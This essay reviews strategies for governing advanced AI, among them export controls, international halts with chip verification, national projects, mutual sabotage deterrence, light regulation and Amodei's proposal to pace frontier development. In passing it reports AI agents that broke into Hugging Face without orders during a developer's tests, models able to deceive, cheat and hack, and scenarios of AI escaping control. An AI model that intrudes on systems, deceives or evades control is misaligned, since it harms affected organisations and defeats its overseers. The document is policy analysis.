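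Amodei proposed easing the first tension by ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies, then spending the extra time on safety. If export controls extended democracies' lead from 12 months to 24, democracies could spend 18 of those months on safety and still be 6 months ahead.

At the time, Amodei thought that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had become more worried about the speed of progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. He still wanted to deny chips to China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

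Export controls may buy time for safety, but they also give a rival reason to fear permanent inferiority, and that fear can make a preventive attack look rational. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

The extra time could also disappear suddenly if China stole the leading model, which would erase most of the 24-month lead in the example. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a framework with five levels of security, of which only the highest can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A slowdown that both countries joined and could verify would ease the tension better than one that depended on keeping a lead.

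### Who gets access?

Restricting access to the strongest models hinders terrorists but makes a coup easier.

To see how these effects could balance, suppose each organisation with access to a model adds a 0.1% chance that terrorists will get hold of it and cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of an AI-enabled coup is 10% divided by the number of organisations with access. With one organisation, the total risk is about 10%, nearly all from coups. With ten, it is about 2%, split equally between coups and terrorism. With 100, it is about 10% again, but nearly all from terrorism. The real best number is unknown, and it would change as models became more dangerous.

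Open weights let anyone remove a model's safeguards, but they also stop a few companies from controlling all the best AI and help independent researchers study safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think it is clear whether the benefits outweigh the harm for powerful models.

The same problem arises when companies propose to restrain themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. He argues that people who take Amodei's warnings seriously should stop entrusting him with so much power.

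One way to ease this tension is to restrict particular abilities, such as help with pathogens, while leaving the rest of a model widely available. Where only a few people can use the full model, outside assessors could have enough access to check how they use it.

### Watching everyone to catch a few

Few people want to start a pandemic, so a government that looks for them among ordinary AI users will mostly find innocent people. Suppose 100 of a model's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a monitoring system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people.

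Investigating every suspected case of AI misuse would require a large security service or a great deal of AI. A leader could use the same system to find dissidents. Such surveillance could even make war more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that AI surveillance may help dictatorships centred on one person survive, and cites research that these regimes are significantly more likely to start military disputes.

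Governments could reduce this danger by checking fewer people at more important points. If only 50,000 people a year ordered materials that could be used for a biological weapon, the same error rate would flag about 50 innocent customers. Some plotters would get their materials elsewhere, but the state would not need to read everyone's conversations. A law could also require the police to get a warrant before a developer gave them a user's conversations.

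### Secrets and suspicious rivals

Developers need some secrecy to prevent theft, and racing gives them another reason for it. But a government that can't see what its rival has built may assume the worst, as Americans did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Secrecy also causes problems at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the public can't hold developers to account for work it can't see, and a model with secret loyalties would be easier to hide in a closed project.

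Countries could share some information that might calm a rival without giving thieves what they want. They could disclose how many advanced chips they have, how their models perform on tests of dangerous abilities, and what has gone wrong, without revealing weights or training methods. This would ease the tension only if the rival could verify the information and found it reassuring.

### How one disaster can start another

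The risks can also affect each other without any safety measure going wrong. A war scare, for example, can make loss of control more likely. Suppose six more months of testing would reduce the chance that a military AI escapes control from 5% to 1%. A government at peace would probably wait. But if it thought the delay would raise its chance of losing a war by 10 percentage points, and considered losing the war as bad as losing control of the AI, it would deploy the system now.

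Rivalry between states can also put dangerous AI in the hands of terrorists. A government that stole a frontier model might share it with an armed group it supported, or fail to protect its own copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a thief is effectively in the developer's position and can use existing alignment techniques to make the model serve new goals.

A misaligned system could also provoke an international crisis. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no orders to attack it. If similar agents entered a rival's missile-warning network, officials there would see an attack coming from American computers. The American government could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but the officials might not believe this in time.

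### How smaller wars could raise all three risks

Research on AI and war has mostly been about great powers. Kempkey and colleagues study everything else, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They question the assumption that these conflicts matter much less than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk. Their alternative is that the difference in importance is less than a factor of ten. They consider three hypotheses, that smaller wars:

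- make great-power war more likely
- increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism
- increase the expected harm from losing control of AI.

For the first hypothesis they use two models. Model A follows a particular war as it escalates:

*risk = number of smaller wars × share that draw in opposing great powers × share of those that come close to great-power war × share that diplomacy fails to defuse*

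There were 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose there are about 60, and 10% of them draw in opposing great powers. If 5% of those escalate dangerously and diplomacy fails in 10% of the dangerous cases, the risk of great-power conflict is 3%. If diplomacy fails in 20% of them, the risk doubles to 6%.

Model B covers wars that damage relations between great powers without drawing them in directly:

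*risk = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × share of crises that become wars*

An instability effect of 1 means smaller wars make no difference, and 1.5 means they raise the existing risk by half. Many wars that are individually harmless in Model A could still have a large combined effect in Model B.

Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars probably raise the risk of great-power war in three ways. Most directly, great powers that back opposite sides, as they already do in several conflicts, can be dragged in by their allies or by accident. For example, a clash between Chinese and Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. Smaller wars also spread disinformation and lead countries to change patrons, which makes commitments harder to judge. Finally, countries use these wars to test weapons. In Ukraine, one AI system flags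 about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn from the war. Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. Ukraine's cheap drones, for instance, may favour defenders, which would be stabilising.

The Cold War is the main evidence against the first route, because its dozens of proxy wars never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it. American warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. Leaders usually had hours to decide and ways to talk to each other, and AI could weaken both safeguards.

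The fact that no proxy war led to war between the superpowers is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If 40 proxy wars had each carried a 5% chance of superpower war, there would still have been a 13% chance of avoiding one every time. The Korean War, which began as a civil war, did become a great-power war, though not one between the superpowers.

For terrorism, Kempkey and colleagues estimate how AI and conflict might change the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. Their terms come from a scale used in British intelligence, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. These are their judgements for the future, as AI improves:

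| Route | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters and states pass on skills and weapons from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

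The first route depends most on war, because fighters learn skills there that they can't download, such as how to keep a drone working when an enemy is trying to stop it. So far, there is evidence of people passing on ordinary military skills, but not advanced AI. Overall, smaller wars are likely to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, according to the paper.

The third hypothesis is the most speculative and has no numerical model. A government in a long war might deploy unsafe AI to avoid defeat, then give it more information and authority as officials became scarce. If the AI misbehaved, outsiders might fail to notice, to tell that AI was responsible, or to reach the machines. But commanders might avoid unpredictable systems because a failure in battle could be devastating, and AI could improve oversight by making war zones easier to observe. All of this assumes that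 people fighting smaller wars get access to AI capable enough to be dangerous.

Kempkey and colleagues find the usual view, that smaller wars matter much less, poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism. They consider loss of control a priority for further research. Their findings are a good argument for studying smaller wars, but don't establish that these wars are within a factor of ten of great-power conflict in importance. They never estimate great-power risk, and their probabilities are for whether a risk rises at all, so a rise from 1% to 1.01% would count.

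Their most useful result may be a list of five variables that recur across the routes:

- the quality of information, which disinformation and fake videos can damage
- the time leaders have to make decisions
- how threatened great powers feel
- the spread of military and AI capabilities
- the erosion of norms, such as those against arming terrorist groups.

Improving any of these could reduce several dangers at once. The estimates for the separate routes also can't simply be combined, because the arms-race and terrorism estimates both include the spread of AI capabilities.

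### Two shared drivers

Racing and proliferation make all three pathways more dangerous. Developers in a race have less time for alignment and security, so they are more likely to build a misaligned system or let someone steal their model. Racing also gives governments less time to negotiate and more reason to fear that a rival is about to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving alignment would directly remove only one of the catastrophic risks that racing increases, leaving misuse and preventive war.

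As advanced AI spreads, more people might misuse it and more developers might neglect safety. More states, and the armed groups they support, can also gain the means to start a crisis.

Measures against these drivers may avoid the alignment tradeoff because they don't work by making AI more obedient. Suppose misalignment, misuse and war each carry a 3% risk of catastrophe, with no overlap. A technique that halves the misalignment risk but raises the misuse risk to 4% reduces the total from 9% to 8.5%. A measure that cuts all three risks by a fifth reduces it to 7.2%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that reduce takeover or misuse risk without increasing the other "uniform improvements". Their candidates include easing races, independent risk assessments before deployment, and requiring providers of computing power to know who their customers are.

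Even these measures can bring back the other tensions if governments design them badly. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, and a government that fights proliferation by letting a single company own the best models makes a coup easier. Protecting weights from theft comes closer to helping against all the risks. It keeps models from terrorists and preserves time for safety work without denying access to lawful users. It requires some secrecy, but a developer can hide how it guards the weights and still publish what the model can do.

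## What strategies have been proposed, and how would each work?

Easing races and guarding model weights would fit into almost any plan for advanced AI. The plans differ over who should build it, how fast, and who may stop whom. Barnett and Scher describe four: an international halt, a national project to win the race, a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and light regulation that leaves most decisions to companies. They want the halt and consider the other three reckless. They say little about proposals to strengthen society's defences instead of restricting AI, or to slow development without stopping it.

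### An off switch first, then a halt

A halt would stop frontier AI development everywhere until researchers had good reason to think it could continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. They therefore ask governments to start with an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. People who doubt that AI will escape control could still support building the Off Switch, because its monitoring would also help against terrorists and destabilising military projects.

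MIRI's *Summary* of the scenarios describes a short pause in AI development that would give governments time to set up a long moratorium covering every country. A disaster might frighten governments into pausing, or they might act before one happens, since the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from. One country could also pause alone and use this as leverage for a global agreement, if it was confident that its rivals' AI was not yet dangerous. Under the moratorium, much of today's AI would stay in use, and researchers could still build narrow systems for medicine and biology.

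For a halt to work, the major powers have to join before anyone builds a system that nobody can stop, and they have to be able to detect cheating. Scientists also have to use the time well. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how development would eventually restart.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the strongest argument against a moratorium. Armed forces want some of the very abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking and autonomous operation. Without verification or a threat of force, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but it is weaker against the halt with inspections and penalties that Barnett and Scher propose.

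An off switch could also give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Barnett and Scher accept that someone might abuse it for authoritarian ends and suggest that several countries enforce it together. MIRI thinks the risk of lock-in would be higher if the halt came after one country had become dominant.

### How inspectors could check chips and data centres

Training a frontier model requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Most come from Taiwanese factories that depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments could therefore record each chip as it leaves the factory. MIRI warns that this becomes much harder if chipmaking spreads to more places before governments act.

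The draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model from 2022, to be in a monitored facility. The second limit is so low because it is meant to stop anyone from quickly reaching the banned total in secret. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach that total, while 10,000 hidden ones could reach it in three days.

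Inspectors would have three jobs:

- **Locating known chips.** They could count chips in person and compare serial numbers with sales records. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest updating chips' built-in software so that they report their location. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away.
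- **Finding hidden ones.** The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and give off heat that satellites can detect. But 10,000 chips might need only as much power as a large factory, so inspectors would also depend on whistleblowers, spies and gaps in the sales records.
- **Checking what the chips are doing.** The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between thousands of chips, so inspectors could limit those connections. They could also make operators keep records of their computations, then rerun random samples on a trusted machine.

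Inspectors need to check only a small sample of the recorded work. If 1% of it breaks the rules, checking 500 random pieces gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one violation, however many chips there are. This works only if the records are accurate and include every chip. Companies and armies would also worry about inspectors learning their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI examine the code on site and report only whether the code complies, though they call this speculative.

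Better algorithms are the most serious threat to the system. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years the 16 chips could do in about seven months what would once have taken them five years. MIRI therefore wants to restrict the publication of algorithmic improvements and steer leading researchers towards safer work. Governments would find these restrictions much harder to verify, because a researcher can carry an idea across a border without any equipment.

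### Racing to a decisive advantage

Some people agree that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous but think a halt would fail, so they want a democracy to build it first. The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for this in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems that do AI research to make a decade of progress in a year or less, and so produce superintelligence. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He also thought companies couldn't protect it from Chinese spies, so the US government would have to take charge.

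Part of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a longer American lead leaves more time to make AI safe. After winning, America could share the benefits with countries that agreed not to build dangerous AI.

In the strategy Barnett and Scher describe, the government would secure the laboratories, restrict chip exports and bring the leading developers into one project. The project would automate AI research and build superintelligence, then use it to shut down rival projects and perhaps to impose an American-led order. To succeed, the project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war, overcome any technical limits, align its AI, turn its lead into real power and stop its own leaders from seizing that power. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each of these seven conditions after meeting the earlier ones, it would have about a 21% chance of meeting them all.

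*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is the most systematic reply. It argues that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cared only about itself. The paper describes a choice between racing and holding back, with scores for how well each combination turns out for the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
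| Race, as advocates see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

Under the advocates' scores, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because racing makes every kind of AI catastrophe more likely. They also argue that racing undermines the safety research its advocates rely on. They borrow a model from Joe Carlsmith in which AI stays safe as long as developers know how to handle the most capable system. Tests can show that the next system will be beyond what developers can handle, but this helps only a developer who can stop. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety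 research before the next one replaces it.

They lower the prize for racing alone from 4 to 3 because being first may not be enough. Suppose AI progresses through 30 levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. AI that rapidly improved itself could open up a large gap, but it would also be more likely to escape control, and then no country would have the advantage.

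The paper's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant choice depends on its claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. On the paper's own scores, racing does at least as well as holding back whatever the rival does, and it does better if the rival races. If a rival would race 90% of the time when we raced, racing would score 1.2 on average, and holding back would score higher only if it cut the rival's chance of racing to below 60%.

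Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact scores seriously. Still, the calculation suggests that the most important question is how much American restraint would influence China. In 2025 they thought no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many of the best models had open weights. That evidence is now more than a year old. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

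### Threatening to sabotage each other

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the national project because rivals would intervene. Satellites would easily spot a secret compound in an American desert, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. China would expect the project to end in American domination or in an AI that nobody controlled, so it would try to stop the project before either happened.

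"Superintelligence Strategy," a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No great power would try to build a superintelligence, because each would know that the others would disable the project. This would delay superintelligence without a treaty. The paper also proposes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and staying competitive, for example by making more chips at home.

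Governments would have a ladder of increasingly aggressive options:

1. They spy on a rival's laboratory, for example by hacking its researchers' phones.
2. They sabotage it secretly, by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with software.
4. They bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. They threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

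Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a precedent for the second step. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

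Deterrence by sabotage depends on timing. Barnett and Scher point out that states would have to detect and disable a project before it gave its owner a decisive advantage:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to disrupt < time left before a decisive advantage*

Suppose spies need three months to notice a dangerous project, leaders need one to decide and saboteurs need two to act. Those six months are enough if the project is a year from success. But if its AI starts to do research ten times as fast, that year's work would take about five weeks. A rival would therefore have to act before the automated research began, when the evidence would be less clear.

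According to Barnett and Scher, laboratories would also need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but not foreign intelligence agencies. Companies that improved their security for good reasons could make the standoff less stable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI helped laboratories fix their own software flaws, cyberattacks might stop working, and missiles would be the only credible threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model there. Deterrence also requires every leader to believe already that superintelligence is possible, because one who thinks it is a fantasy will neither expect an attack nor understand why one happened. Destroying data centres also wouldn't stop progress in algorithms, so in the long run the threat could only slow AI down.

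*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes several measures to reduce the danger of escalation. It recommends that governments explain in advance what they would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles to sabotage a project. Governments could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that just serves customers.

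These measures would help, but secret sabotage doesn't deter a country that mistakes it for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues like this kind of sabotage partly because training runs are so unpredictable that the victim may not notice an attack. Once countries know that sabotage happens, they may also blame a rival for an ordinary bug. Leaders would have to act on incomplete intelligence about something that hadn't happened yet, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to miss.

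Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that MAIM already describes the present situation, because states can sabotage each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so. If they are right, refusing to plan for MAIM wouldn't remove the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They can't tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the higher risk of nuclear war, but they think deterrence might buy time. Barnett and Scher hope deterrence could lead to something better, because countries that let each other watch their data centres closely enough to make the threats work would already have built much of an off switch.

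### Light regulation and strong defences

People who propose halts, national projects or sabotage assume that advanced AI will be extraordinarily dangerous or extraordinarily powerful. Others think governments should mostly let companies develop AI without interference. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has said that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fears about it are "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a policy of no testing requirements, no export controls and open release of the best models would arm rivals and terrorists.

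In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a more developed version of light regulation that he called defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, rather than try to slow all technology down. His examples include better air filtering, faster vaccines, software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help people check what they read.

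Defences such as cleaner indoor air and masks work whoever the attacker is and whether or not AI was involved. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others. If cleaner indoor air halves transmission and masks cut the rest by 40%, each person infects only 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. But if each person would have infected ten others, the same measures only cut this to three, and the disease keeps spreading.

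Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because they think some technologies, above all biological weapons, are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Buterin, a leading advocate of defence, doesn't rely on it alone either. In a 2025 follow-up, he proposed holding in reserve the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. He would use this ability only if milder measures, such as making companies pay for harm, were not enough.

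Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in rejecting restrictions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because new abilities have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Regulation slows adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

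If this is right, society will have time to notice and fix problems. People can also control imperfectly aligned AI as they control other unreliable systems, by limiting its access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse are often outside the model. A model that writes a polite email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but the recipient's email filter can check the links and where the message came from.

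"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposes a policy of resilience. This includes better protection for critical systems, more public knowledge about how people use AI, protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and enough technical expertise in government to respond quickly. They oppose non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because they think it would backfire. As training gets cheaper, governments could enforce it only with increasingly intrusive measures. It would also concentrate power and keep useful tools from defenders. And if most of society relied on a few companies' models, a single flaw could cause failures in many places at once.

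The case for resilience holds even if they are wrong about the pace of AI. Better defences against epidemics and cyberattacks are useful in almost any future, while non-proliferation does harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But resilience may not be enough, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't slow down the fastest user, who could be a criminal or an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a developer's own tests, so the break-in didn't depend on institutions adopting them. AI companies are in the best position to speed up AI, and they have also been among the quickest to adopt it, using it to build better AI.

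### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei wants a strategy between resilience and a halt. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

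Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the simple models of the time. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Under the September plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Democracies and their companies would then agree on limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

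*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the training or release of unacceptably dangerous models. It would also limit the speed of development by making companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater abilities before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

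The 60-day wait before a company uses a new model for research is meant to slow a feedback loop in which each better model immediately helps build the next. Research continues during the wait because staff can still use the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company does in 60 days what it could have done in about 55 with the new one, so it loses about 5 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is gradual and more effect if self-improvement accelerates.

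Someone would have to define "significantly greater" abilities, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Evaluators would need records of how staff used the new model. The rule would also have to cover competitors, who could otherwise buy access to the model and use it in their own research.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is starting with a much shorter wait of 14 days, and that this shows the pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

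### Too weak, or too convenient?

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day period would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reached similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would delay AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay to training would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. Both sets of estimates come from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Lifland's post, so they aren't independent. Lifland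 also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The deeper disagreement is over how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home can't be enough. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research now to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume research only if China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then as slowly as it safely can.

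The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that careful companies can build it safely. Many supporters of pacing don't want anything close to a halt. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, as saying that the slowdown would be temporary and that progress would still be "much faster than even today's rate".

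Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. It said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

Other critics suspect that pacing would benefit Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, but firms that make many small, specialised models can't. For example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earned $50 billion, but 20% from one that earned $100 million.

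This objection is strongest if the rules apply to everyone. A law that covered only frontier models would spare most small companies, and the waiting period would restrict the leading developers. But exempting small models would leave a gap. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and modify.

Karpf makes a different argument about capture, that the evaluators would not stay independent. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earned far less, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors have the government behind them. Without that backing, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books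 before Enron collapsed.

The November plan partly answers this, because it would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes passages that are hard to reconcile with simple self-interest. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and doesn't want compliance with the new rules to protect companies from being sued. METR, which began assessing Anthropic in October, has since reported that AI help was making the company's models improve nearly twice as fast. That finding was uncomfortable for a company promising to slow down, but it doesn't show what would happen if evaluators wanted to stop a profitable release.

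Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's example pushes other companies to adopt better safety practices. This works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but staying in the lead also pushes the others to go faster. Mowshowitz believes that even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. If so, encouraging the rest to copy them is a poor reason to speed up the race.

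## Which strategy is best if one pathway dominates?

Barnett and Scher rated each of their four strategies on how much loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in it would involve:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| National project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
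| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Two researchers who favour a halt made these judgements, mainly from general descriptions of the strategies. The table dates from May 2025, so it has no row for Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development.

No strategy does better than the halt in any column. Someone who accepts the ratings should therefore prefer a halt that works, or at least be indifferent, whichever pathway they think dominates. Their view of the pathways affects only the order of the other three strategies:

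- If misalignment dominates, the threat of sabotage is the best alternative, because it would keep AI progress slower than the other two.
- If war dominates, the best alternative is light-touch regulation. MIRI expects a race between companies to be "somewhat quieter" than one led by a government.
- If misuse dominates, sabotage and the national project tie with each other and with the halt, since all three would keep the strongest models away from terrorists.
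- If lock-in dominates, sabotage and light-touch regulation tie, again level with the halt.

The national project is never the best alternative on its own, because the threat of sabotage rates at least as well in every column.

### What if the halt fails?

The table's ratings rest on Barnett and Scher's assumption that countries could agree on a halt and enforce it. They list the difficulty of doing so as a drawback, but it doesn't affect the ratings. A government can only choose to attempt a halt, and the attempt might fail.

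To see how much this matters, score low as 1, mid as 2 and high as 3, and count all four columns equally. The halt then totals 5, sabotage 8, and the other two strategies 10 each. Suppose a failed halt ends in a race between national projects. If the halt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected score of attempting it is:

*5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p*

Attempting a halt is better than sabotage, which scores 8, only if the halt succeeds more than 40% of the time. If only misalignment counts, a successful halt scores 1, a failed one 3 and sabotage 2, so the halt has to succeed more than 50% of the time. If only lock-in counts, attempting a halt can never beat sabotage, because a successful halt would only equal it and a failed one would be worse. So when a halt can fail, the best strategy again depends on which pathway dominates.

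The example favors sabotage because it assumes the standoff holds. If the standoff could also collapse into a race, the halt would need to be only 40% as likely to succeed as the standoff to be the better strategy. For instance, a halt with a 25% chance of success would be better than a standoff with a 50% chance.

All these thresholds depend on treating ranks as quantities, but the ratings don't establish that high is three times as bad as low. If each step meant ten times the risk, with scores of 1, 10 and 100, the halt would have to succeed about 63% of the time with equal weights, and 91% if only misalignment counted. The steps also may not be equal. MIRI's 2026 summary says that light-touch regulation may carry only a "slightly lower" risk of war and lock-in than a national project, but the table puts a full step between them in both columns.

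Weighting the pathways equally is also hard to defend. A commenter on the LessWrong post about Barnett and Scher's paper points out that war and misuse seem very different from extinction, and that policymakers may have to make trade-offs between them. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone, but a nuclear war to leave billions alive, should give loss of control much more weight.

A rival comparison reaches a less one-sided result. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, published in 2024, compares a moratorium, a Western national project and "cooperative development", in which regulation helps trustworthy developers stay ahead. It assumes that all three are possible, though it considers the moratorium the hardest to bring about. The best choice depends on how difficult alignment is and how soon AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely:

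- Cooperative development is best if there is plenty of time, especially if alignment is easy.
- A national project becomes more attractive if alignment is fairly easy but such AI is less than five years away.
- A moratorium is best if alignment is very hard, unless such AI is decades away.

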